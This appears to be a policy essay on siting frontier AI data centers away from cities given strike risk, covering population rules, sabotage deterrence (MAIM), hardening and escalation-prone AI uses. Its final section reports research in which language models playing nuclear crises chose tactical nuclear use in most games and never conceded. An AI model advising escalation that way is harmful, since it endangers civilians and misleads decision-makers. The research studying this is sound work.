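The Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation Factors for Stationary Power Reactor Site Applications* (1996) requires the distance from a reactor to the nearest densely populated town to be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone. If the zone reaches 3 miles from the reactor, the town must be at least 4 miles away. The edge of the town is where dense housing stops, regardless of the official city limits.

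The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024), adds that the population density around a site should be no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 20 miles. A site could still meet this limit with 628,000 people within 20 miles. The count includes people who work in the area, weighted by the share of their time spent there. Population is projected about five years ahead, and later growth does not by itself lead to new restrictions on a plant.

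The method used to site nuclear reactors, working back from an accident to a distance, could also be used for data centers. A reactor's exclusion area is large enough that a person at its edge would receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem in any two hours after a serious accident. The reactor distances themselves don't apply to data centers, because a burning data center releases smoke and perhaps battery fumes, but nothing that would make a district uninhabitable. An agency could instead model a missile strike on a gigawatt data center, including misses and fires in fuel tanks, and draw the zones from the results.

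In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its preference for thinly populated areas but allow reactors in denser ones if an assessment of risks and benefits to society justified it, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A similar exception for data centers would need care, because the company arguing for a denser site would also profit from it.

### Memphis and Richland Parish compared

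Colossus 2 is at the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee, close to the Mississippi state line. Meta is building Hyperion among fields in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Epoch AI expects the two to reach similar sizes, with Colossus 2 at about 1,531 megawatts of computing hardware in 2027 and Hyperion at about 1,632 megawatts in 2028.

The 2020 census gives a rough idea of how many people live around each site. Memphis has about 830 people per square kilometer and Southaven, across the state line, has about 510, for an average of 670 around Colossus 2. Richland Parish has about 14. Most of the figures below are these densities multiplied by the area of each circle. For the 30 km circle around Colossus 2, it is safer to add up the populations of Memphis and five neighboring cities that lie within it (Southaven, Horn Lake, Olive Branch, Germantown and West Memphis).

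| Distance | Residents near Colossus 2 | Residents near Hyperion | Most allowed at the reactor density | Number at the average US density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 2,100 | 40 | 600 | 110 |
| 5 km | 53,000 | 1,100 | 15,000 | 2,800 |
| 30 km | At least 820,000 | 39,000 | 546,000 | 102,000 |

The figures for 1 km are the least reliable because people are not spread evenly. Colossus 2 is in an industrial district, so fewer people may live right beside it than the average suggests. For an actual permit decision, regulators should use census blocks, the smallest areas for which the census publishes counts. They should also count the people within a set distance of the generators. Colossus 2 gets much of its power from gas turbines in Southaven, so some of the people at risk live in another state.

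Even with these errors, the gap is large. About 50 times as many people live within 5 km of Colossus 2 as within 5 km of Hyperion. Colossus 2 would fail the reactor guidance at all three distances, and Hyperion would easily pass.

A stricter but still simple rule, based on the last column, could require a new frontier site to have no homes within 1 km and a population density no higher than the US average, about 94 people per square mile, within 5 km and within 30 km. Most US land would qualify, since most Americans live in a small part of the country. A fourth condition would cover people who depend on the same power plant or substation as the site. Other countries would need their own limits, since some, such as the Netherlands, have hardly any land this sparsely populated.

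Construction workers should count as well. When it announced Hyperion, Meta forecast about 5,000 of them at the peak. If each spends 50 of the week's 168 hours on site, they count as about 1,490 residents under the reactor method. That more than doubles the population within 5 km, to about 2,600, which is just inside the limit.

### Where frontier sites are now

Few of the largest sites would pass. New Carlisle is a town of about 1,900 people, but South Bend and La Porte, with a combined population of about 125,000, lie within 30 km. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene is on the edge of a city of about 125,000.

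The five largest planned sites listed by Epoch AI are no more remote as a group. They include New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Hyperion. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which would be the largest at 2,263 megawatts, is in Mount Pleasant, next to the city of Racine. Stargate New Mexico is in the desert near Santa Teresa, a short drive from El Paso and Ciudad Juárez, which together have more than two million people. An attack there could kill people in Mexico. Hyperion is the only one of the five with no city of 50,000 or more people within 30 km.

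Companies already choose rural sites for reasons other than safety. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new American data centers are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. However, a rural site can still be close to a city.

### Power, water, fiber and time

Cheap land lets companies buy large sites, which keep neighbors far from the buildings, though companies may not have intended this. A proposed campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres, according to the Modern War Institute. If the land were roughly round and the buildings stood in the middle, the nearest neighbor would be about 7 km away. For a 13,000-acre site in Montana, the distance would be about 4 km.

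Power is harder to find than land. In parts of the United States, a new grid connection can take years, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Many developers therefore build their own generators beside the data center. The Utah campus would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Generating power on site protects other electricity users, but gas turbines are in short supply and the generators may also need water.

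Some large data centers use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. At 300 gallons per household, that would supply about 17,000 homes, more than twice as many as Richland Parish has. Cooling systems that pipe liquid directly to the chips can use much less. A dry, empty region might meet a population rule and still be a bad choice for a site that relies on evaporating water for cooling.

Placing a data center far from its users adds little delay. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so 1,000 km of cable adds 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 for a round trip. The delay is longer than the straight-line distance implies because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along them adds a little time.

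The extra network delay from a remote site barely affects training, because the chips exchange results mostly with others on the same campus. Training data goes in at the start, and the weights come out at the end. A model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send in about 160 seconds, and an extra 10 milliseconds adds almost nothing to that. Distance would matter more if a company trained one model across several campuses, although the capacity of the links between them would probably become a problem before the delay did.

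How much network delay matters for inference depends on the use. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish an answer will not notice an extra 10 milliseconds. In a spoken conversation, where people usually reply within a few tenths of a second, several such delays can add up. An AI agent that makes 100 requests in a row, each waiting for the last, takes a second longer. A system controlling a machine in a factory may need its model in the same building. Brookings also notes that serving users from nearby can reduce the cost of network capacity. These are reasons to keep some inference near cities, but they apply much less to frontier training.

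A remote campus needs at least two fiber routes that do not share a trench or a bridge, so that a single accident can't disconnect it. It also needs technicians who are willing to live nearby. Meta expects Hyperion to have about 500 permanent jobs, and a rural parish can probably support that many workers with some housing and training.

Time may be the strongest objection to a remote site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. The record for computing power at one site has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that opens a year late falls far behind. This helps to explain why xAI, the company behind Colossus 2, moved into large existing industrial buildings in Memphis.

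A government could reduce the delay by surveying land in advance, much as the dispersal program did. It would publish a list of places that meet the population rule and have power, water and fiber within reach. Companies could then apply for a site already known to qualify, instead of spending a year planning for one that is then rejected.

### Federal land, foreign sites and China's interior

The US government owns large, empty tracts and has begun to offer some of them for AI data centers. The Department of Energy selected four of its own sites in July 2025, but not all of them are remote. The Idaho National Laboratory covers about 890 square miles of high desert, enough for a very wide buffer, while Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, adjoins a city of 31,000 and is not far from Knoxville. None of the three largest operating sites or five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list is on federal land.

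Military bases are a worse choice. The Air Force has also offered land to data center developers, but many bases house families, and putting a commercial data center among military targets increases its chance of being hit in a war unrelated to AI. The 1951 dispersal guidance was for industry to stay 10 to 20 miles from major military installations.

Building abroad moves the danger to people in another country. In May 2025 the United States announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that the host government could demand access to data or use the site as leverage, and that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's safety. The March strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf show that such sites can be attacked. An attack on an American project in a third country would also bring another government into the crisis.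 To protect civilians, a foreign site should have to meet the same population rule as one at home.

China has been sending computing inland since 2022 under a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Several of the program's eight national hubs are in western and northern regions with cheap power, cool air and spare land, but three are in the densely populated east, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The program was meant to relieve crowded eastern cities and save energy, not to protect people from an attack. Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has a data center that Epoch AI examined in November 2026, is near Hohhot, whose municipality has more than three million people. The program shows that a government can steer data centers toward particular regions, but to keep them far from people, China would still have to choose emptier places within those regions.

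### Underground and in orbit

Companies already run ordinary data centers in old mines and bunkers, but doing this at frontier scale would be much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction underground could take three to five times as long as on the surface, or six to ten years for a two-year project. Total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Adding more chips later would also be difficult.

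Burying a data center under a city would be a poor substitute for moving it away. The rock might contain a fire and protect the neighbors from a small strike, but the power lines and cooling equipment would still need to reach the surface, where an attacker could hit them. If an attacker used a much heavier weapon to reach the chips, people nearby could be worse off than if the data center were in an ordinary building.

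A data center in orbit has no neighbors on the ground, but empty land is the more practical option for the next few years. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 processor in November 2025, and Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027. Both projects are tiny compared with the largest sites on Earth. Matching the power supplied to New Carlisle's computers would take about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels in constant sunlight, assuming they turn 30% of it into electricity, along with large radiators to get rid of the heat. An attack in orbit might kill nobody directly, but the debris could destroy satellites that people rely on for navigation, weather forecasts and communication.

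### Sites already in cities

Colossus 2 would be hard to move, and a rule requiring it to move would meet fierce resistance. Truman's policy avoided this problem by focusing on new and expanding plants. According to Galison, a 1954 Milwaukee report went slightly further and proposed banning new building in the city's core except to replace existing structures.

A data center version could freeze frontier computing capacity at urban sites. Colossus 2 still had about 585 megawatts of planned expansion to come in November 2026, which would be built elsewhere. The freeze alone would not protect anyone in Memphis, because the existing site would still be among the largest in the world.

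When the chips wear out or become obsolete, typically after several years, the owner could next install their replacements at a remote site and use the old building for services that benefit from being near customers. This costs far less than moving a working cluster. It would make Memphis safer only if frontier research in the old building stopped altogether. The city would also have to wait years for the change, and a government might ask for better fire protection, evacuation plans and public warnings in the meantime.

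### Asking the neighbors

Moving a data center from Memphis to the countryside exposes far fewer people, but those few might reasonably ask why it should be them. Ranchers in South Dakota asked similar questions in 1960, when they formed an association of nearly 150 members. They wanted to know how the Air Force had picked the sites for its missile silos and whether it would pay for lower land values. One owner offered to donate land if the Air Force moved a silo from the middle of a wheat field to the corner, but the Air Force refused. By July 1961, three-quarters of the owners of proposed missile sites had agreed to let construction begin. Critics called those who refused unpatriotic, and the government could take their land and pay what it considered a fair price.

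Landowners received payments for their land, but everyone in the area lived with the missiles. In *Nuclear Country*, the historian Catherine McNicol Stock describes people on the northern plains as living in "the middle of a thousand nuclear bullseyes".

Communities have more power over data centers than those ranchers had over missiles, and some are using it. Brookings reported in August 2026 that bills for statewide moratoriums on new data centers were advancing in some states with bipartisan support, and that some counties already had moratoriums. Residents object that data centers use a lot of electricity and water, change the land and create few jobs. In Memphis, people have campaigned against pollution from the turbines that power xAI's data centers.

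Brookings' list of complaints does not include the risk of an attack, so a county that accepts a data center in return for tax revenue has not necessarily accepted the risk of becoming a target. A fair process would disclose that risk plainly in the public documents before the vote, along with the results of any blast and fire modeling. It would also include a check on whether poor or minority communities were being given more than their share of such sites, as the NRC guidance does for reactors. Officials may worry that this would frighten people into voting no, and some places would refuse, so the list of surveyed sites should be long enough to allow for refusals.

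Compensation is much cheaper at a remote site. Paying $10,000 a year to every resident within 5 km would cost about $11 million a year around Hyperion and $530 million around Colossus 2. A gigawatt data center costs tens of billions of dollars to build, so $11 million a year would barely affect the budget. The payments should go to tenants as well as landowners, and the data center's owner should offer to buy the homes of people who would rather leave.

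## Whether a remote data center is more likely to be attacked

Paying a data center's neighbors compensates them for the risk of an attack, but moving the data center may also change that risk. A rival that would not bomb a data center in a suburb might be willing to bomb one surrounded by fields. If so, remote siting could make attacks more likely, even though it is meant to make them less deadly.

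### How remoteness could invite an attack

The objection has four steps.

1. A leader considering a strike weighs what it would achieve against its costs, such as retaliation, lost allies and anger at home.
2. Those costs rise with the number of civilians the strike kills.
3. A strike on a remote site kills fewer civilians.
4. A remote site is therefore cheaper to strike, and some leaders who would have left an urban site alone will attack it.

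Some descriptions of remote siting sound like the objection that it makes an attack more likely. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recommends it to people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, because rivals could then sabotage data centers with "less loss of life and lower escalation risk". Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the plan as building in rural areas where data centers "could be safely targeted without civilian casualties".

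The second step is the weakest. A government whose territory has just been hit by missiles has strong reasons to retaliate whether they killed 20 people or 500. Retaliation may not depend on deaths at all, since the American warnings of a nuclear response also cover cyberattacks. Delaney also notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at the United States, Americans apparently would not know whether they were nuclear. The danger of mistaking the attack for a nuclear one is the same whether a missile is heading for Memphis or for Richland Parish, and it arises before the death toll is known.

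Some remote locations would make a crisis worse. The United States keeps its Minuteman nuclear missiles in silos in thinly populated parts of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. A missile aimed at a data center there could look like an attack on the American nuclear force, so a siting rule should exclude land near the silos, even where few people live.

The objection is stronger for covert attacks. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up a data center. If an explosion at a rural site killed nobody, it might pass for an ordinary crime, and the US government might prefer not to escalate. The government would find it very hard to hold back if the explosion had killed hundreds of people in a city.

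### Using residents as shields

A state that leaves a data center in a city to discourage an attack is using the residents as shields, exposing them to danger while the project gets most of the benefit. Additional Protocol I forbids states from using civilians to shield military objectives and requires them, as far as feasible, to avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas. Those rules would apply to a commercial data center only if an army started to use it.

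The presence of civilians nearby also does not reliably deter an attack. Russia struck data centers in Kyiv, and Ukraine struck them in two regional capitals, though those countries were already at war. If a data center in a city is attacked, many more people die than at a remote site, and their deaths put pressure on the government to hit back harder.

### How much more likely an attack would have to be

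Remote siting saves lives if it reduces the deaths per attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of an attack. Suppose a strike would kill 500 people at an urban site and 20 at a remote one, and the urban site has a 1% chance of being hit during its lifetime. The urban site's expected toll is 5 deaths, and the remote site would need a 25% chance of being hit to have the same expected toll.

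That calculation leaves out the deaths in any war that follows. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *D* the deaths at the site, *q* the chance that an attack leads to a wider war, and *W* the deaths in that war. The expected toll is then

*p* × (*D* + *q* × *W*).

The table shows the results if a wider war would kill a million people. All of these numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

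| Chance that an attack leads to war | Expected deaths per attack, urban | Expected deaths per attack, remote | How many times as likely an attack on the remote site must be to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| 1% for both sites | 10,500 | 10,020 | 1.05 |
| 2% for the urban site, 1% for the remote one | 20,500 | 10,020 | 2.05 |

Deaths at the site matter much less if an attack could start a war. If an attack on either site is equally likely to start one, even a 5% relative increase in the chance of an attack cancels the benefit of moving. If an attack that kills hundreds of city residents is twice as likely to start a war as an attack on the remote site, the remote site would still be slightly better even if moving there doubled the chance of an attack.

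The objection and the reply therefore both depend on how much governments care about the death toll, which is unknown. If they care a lot, remoteness makes an attack more tempting but also makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate. If they care little, remoteness has little effect on either decision, and the lives saved at the site are the deciding factor. Remote siting does worst if the attacker cares about the death toll but the victim retaliates regardless of it. This is possible, but a government planning for it would need some evidence that its rival thinks this way.

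### What strikes on AI chips would achieve

A strike is also less tempting if it would achieve little. A four-stage quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence.

1. Set a target for "effective compute", which is the amount of calculation adjusted for software efficiency. If better software halves the calculation needed for the same result, each chip counts double.
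2. Forecast how much compute each country will have. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, and the model lowers this to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Forecast software progress. More compute speeds this up too, because human researchers and AI systems can run more experiments.
4. Remove some of the compute, run the forecast again and see how much later the country reaches the target.

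The model has three strike scenarios.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers, with 50–90% of the country's compute, or the leading chip factories | Strikes on data centers cause little delay. Strikes on factories cause almost ten times as much at best, but do much less if they come late |
| Medium | Data centers and factories together | The longest possible delay is not much greater, but late strikes remain useful |
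| Maximal | Data centers and factories, then 90% of the new compute each month | A much longer delay than in the other scenarios |

The delays range from roughly one to five years across the scenarios. None is longer than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

Destroying most of a country's AI chips achieves surprisingly little if the factories that make them keep running. Suppose the country's stock doubles every year, from 100 units now to 200 in a year and 400 in two. If an attack destroys 90 units now, new deliveries bring the stock back to 100 in about 11 months. After two years the country has 310 units instead of 400, so it is only about four months behind schedule.

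Attacking the factories prevents this recovery. There are so few advanced chip and packaging plants that destroying them could remove over 90% of future supply for years. An early strike would do the most damage, but a government would then have the least evidence of a serious threat. By the time the evidence was clear, the rival might already have installed most of the chips it needed.

The defender can also pool the chips that survive. In the model, the government can give 90% of them to the leading AI company, which then stops serving customers and uses them all for research. In a simplified example, that company starts with a quarter of the country's chips and uses 63% of their capacity for research, which is about 16% of the national total. After a strike destroys 80% of the country's chips, the company receives 90% of the remainder, or 18% of the original total, so it has slightly more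 research capacity than before the attack. In the model, pooling almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a weaker strike on the factories alone, the leading company can end up further ahead than it would have been without the strike.

The most important assumption is that the defender keeps building as planned. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure more data centers that could be bombed, and the delay could be much longer if the government didn't replace their money. The result also depends on software improving quickly on the surviving chips, and on the attacker not striking other targets, such as researchers. The share of chips destroyed is an input, so the model does not show whether an attacker could destroy that many.

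That would be difficult. The model's cautious estimate is several dozen targets, and a single site might need separate hits on several buildings or grid connections. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts the number in the hundreds and thinks neither country could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack looks especially unlikely to succeed because China would have more targets than the United States would and less ability to strike overseas. The attack would also damage the supply of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use.

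Moving one data center out of a city does not make such a campaign much easier. Suppose an attacker must hit 30 sites, and the strikes would kill 20 people at each of the 25 remote sites and 500 at each of the five in cities. The total is 3,000 deaths, 2,500 of them in cities. Moving one urban site lowers the total to 2,520, while moving all five lowers it to 600. The objection to remote siting therefore grows stronger as more owners choose remote sites.

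An attacker might instead hit a single site as a warning, to force negotiations. The strike would barely delay the project, but the attacker could present it as a limited act. A remote site would suit that purpose best. This is probably the most realistic way that remoteness could make an attack on a major power more likely.

### Whether the threat of sabotage deters anyone

Several critics of MAIM doubt that the threat of sabotage would be enough to prevent dangerous AI projects without an actual strike.

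Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, argue that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a threat that doesn't stop a program can steer the state away from the riskiest methods, especially fully autonomous AI research, and divert resources from research to protection against sabotage. This answer works if the demand is narrow, because a country that can keep its AI industry by giving up one kind of research has something to lose by refusing, unlike a country told to stop everything.

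David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes between deterrence by denial, the threat to make a project fail, and deterrence by punishment, the threat of harm elsewhere. Denial is usually more stable, but it has to be close to certain. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but this only slows the projects down.

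Delay may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten punishment outside the AI project, which carries a much higher risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can check each other's AI work. A delay of one to five years might be long enough. But a country that has just lost its data centers to a rival's missiles is likely to move the project under military protection and trust inspectors less.

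Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the biggest problem with threatening sabotage is that the victim can make threats too. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expects this, it has little reason to stop its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to a related criticism, that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. They say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. But the saboteur still has to fear what the victim will do next. A hacker who leaves no trace has less to fear than a country that launches missiles, so the most believable threat is a cyberattack, which does the damage that is easiest to repair.

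Wildeford and Delaney add that governments treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Arnold's criticism in AI Frontiers is that each side may misjudge the other's AI progress. Chips and data centers are only part of that progress, and better algorithms are much harder to spot from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. The opposite mistake is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think it was building superintelligence and prepare to sabotage the project. Arnold fears a spiral in which each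 side expects the other to attack and therefore wants to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself. They think a rival would have time to react, because in most forecasts autonomous AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Mazarr questions whether there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single advance would justify a war. If he is right, a rival has less reason to strike early. But he accepts that leaders who believe in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief.

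Game theory offers some support for the forecast that states will sabotage each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. When the game is played only once, both sides choose sabotage, and the fear of it does not deter either of them. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds and preemptive strikes.

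Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but a government would be unwise to plan its data centers as if deterrence were sure to work.

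### Hardening a data center

"Hardening" means making a project harder to damage, for example by putting chips underground or improving computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose drastic hardening because MAIM works only if each project remains vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

An underground data center would also take years to build, and satellites could observe the construction. A rival that expected to lose its chance of stopping the project would have a reason to strike before the chips moved underground. Delaney applies similar reasoning to hacking, suggesting that supporters of MAIM should stop short of the highest level of computer security so that rivals can still monitor a project and disrupt it without missiles.

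Mazarr takes the opposite view. He argues that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain from striking first. He proposes hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending AI infrastructure, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War and want a more resilient AI ecosystem, but they do not aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

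The Cold War comparison is imperfect because a protected data center might make a country steadily stronger, while a protected missile silo only lets it answer an attack. A rival that could no longer destroy the chips would still fear what they were producing, and might turn to other targets, such as the power supply or the researchers. Mazarr's plan is safest if AI progress is gradual and the two countries stay close in capability. If one country could suddenly pull far ahead, hardening would protect the project that its rival most wanted to stop.

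Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive alternative, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The promise of retaliation would require no construction, so a rival would have no need to strike before it was ready. But the rival would have to judge whether the promise was a bluff, and a mistake could start a war.

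### Defending against drones and missiles

Owners of critical infrastructure also worry about attackers other than a rival superpower. The Modern War Institute warns that terrorists are likely to see data centers as symbols of the West, and that Russia may use sabotage and other attacks short of open war against sites in northern Europe. Leaving a site exposed to reassure Beijing or Washington would also leave it exposed to these attackers.

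Much of the protection these data centers need would hardly affect a superpower's calculations, because it would not make a frontier project much harder to stop. Nets can stop small drones, fire walls can keep a burning hall from igniting the next, and sealed cooling systems can keep soot out of the electronics. Such measures might have reduced the damage at the Yandex sites, but they would not save a data center from a heavy missile.

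Air defenses that can shoot down a few drones, such as guns and short-range missiles, are unlikely to alarm a rival. A large missile-defense system around a frontier campus would look more like preparation for a race, although an attacker could still try to overwhelm it with more missiles than it could intercept.

| Choice | Rival's incentive to strike before it is ready | Rival's incentive to strike afterward |
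|---|---|---|
| Remote site | Little change | Somewhat higher for a covert attack or a warning strike |
| Protection against fire and small drones | Little change | Lower for terrorists and small raids; little change for a major power |
| Large missile-defense system | Higher if the rival sees it coming | Lower, unless the rival can overwhelm it |
| Chips dispersed over many sites | Higher, since there are fewer targets now than later | Lower, but the rival also finds it harder to see what the owner is doing |
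| Very strong computer security | Higher for hackers, who may soon lose access | Lower for hackers, higher for missiles |
| Deep underground site | Much higher, because construction takes years | Lower for a strike on the chips; other targets become more attractive |

Shooting down a missile does less harm near a remote data center than over a city, because the wreckage is more likely to land in a field than on a residential street. But a remote campus may be too far from a city or military base to be protected by its air defenses, so it would need its own. Those defenses would themselves be military objectives, so they should be placed well away from the data halls and the few homes nearby.

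## Restricting uses of AI that could escalate a conflict

Distance from cities and air defenses can limit the damage when a rival attacks a data center, but they don't help if the crisis begins with something an AI system does, such as breaking into a foreign network or giving a frightened leader bad advice. States and companies can reduce that danger by restricting a few uses of AI, but first they have to distinguish those uses from the many that pose no such risk.

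### A test for escalation-prone uses

A use of AI is escalation-prone if it can affect another state and meets at least one of three conditions.

- Speed: the system acts faster than people can review its actions. If it proposes 200 actions an hour and an officer needs five minutes to judge each one, the officer can review only 12.
- Apparent intent: another government could reasonably take the system's act for a deliberate choice by the state behind it.
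- Target: the system touches nuclear forces or a rival's AI project, where a mistake could look like the start of an attack.

Spam filters are fast, but they pass the test because they don't affect other states. Some systems that few people would ban fail the test, such as the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. Uses that could escalate a conflict need some restriction, but it can be mild.

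| Use | Speed | Apparent intent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | Yes, if it can alert or launch forces by itself | Yes | Yes |
| AI advice to leaders in a crisis | Only if a deadline leaves no time to question it | Yes, once a leader acts on it | Yes, if the advice covers nuclear weapons or sabotage |
| Autonomous cyber operations | Yes | Yes, since victims often suspect a government | Depends on the network |
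| Fully automated AI research | Yes | Yes, as a bid for dominance | Yes, since this is the project that rivals fear |

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack, chooses a response and sends orders. AI could do many jobs in it, from sorting satellite images to launching missiles. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

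Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. On November 16, 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes this alongside a broader promise from France and the United Kingdom, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Suppose an AI system decides whether a radar signal is a missile, and a president then has ten minutes to respond. The American and Chinese wording allows this as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, while the French and British wording also requires a person to be involved in the warning.

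The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used language close to the French and British promise. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A new administration can drop a promise in a posture review on its own but would need Congress to repeal the act. The provision is only a statement of policy, however, and sets no penalty.

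Resolution 80/23 goes further than any of these. It calls for human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines to that effect. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and six nuclear-armed states voted against this one: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Four of the six have promised to keep humans in control, so their votes do not show that they want automated launches. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

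Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February. Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. ETV Bharat reported on December 5 that 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control and warned against putting AI into nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

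*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to sort incoming information for commanders across all the armed services. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command and control to the same system. A president could then still make the final decision but rely mostly on an AI system's summary of events.

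### How language models behave in simulated crises

The quality of AI advice matters even if no machine can launch a missile. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. Several researchers have tested how language models respond to a military crisis, with very different results.

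In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield targets. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

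All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Jacobs mistakenly presents them as models choosing to go further than their own reasoning supported.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use in a much larger test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. No model chose nuclear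 use in more than 2% of answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it in that test, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study. The newer model may be more cautious, but the tests also differ. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with five possible answers, while Payne had models play long games against an opponent, and every game had a winner.

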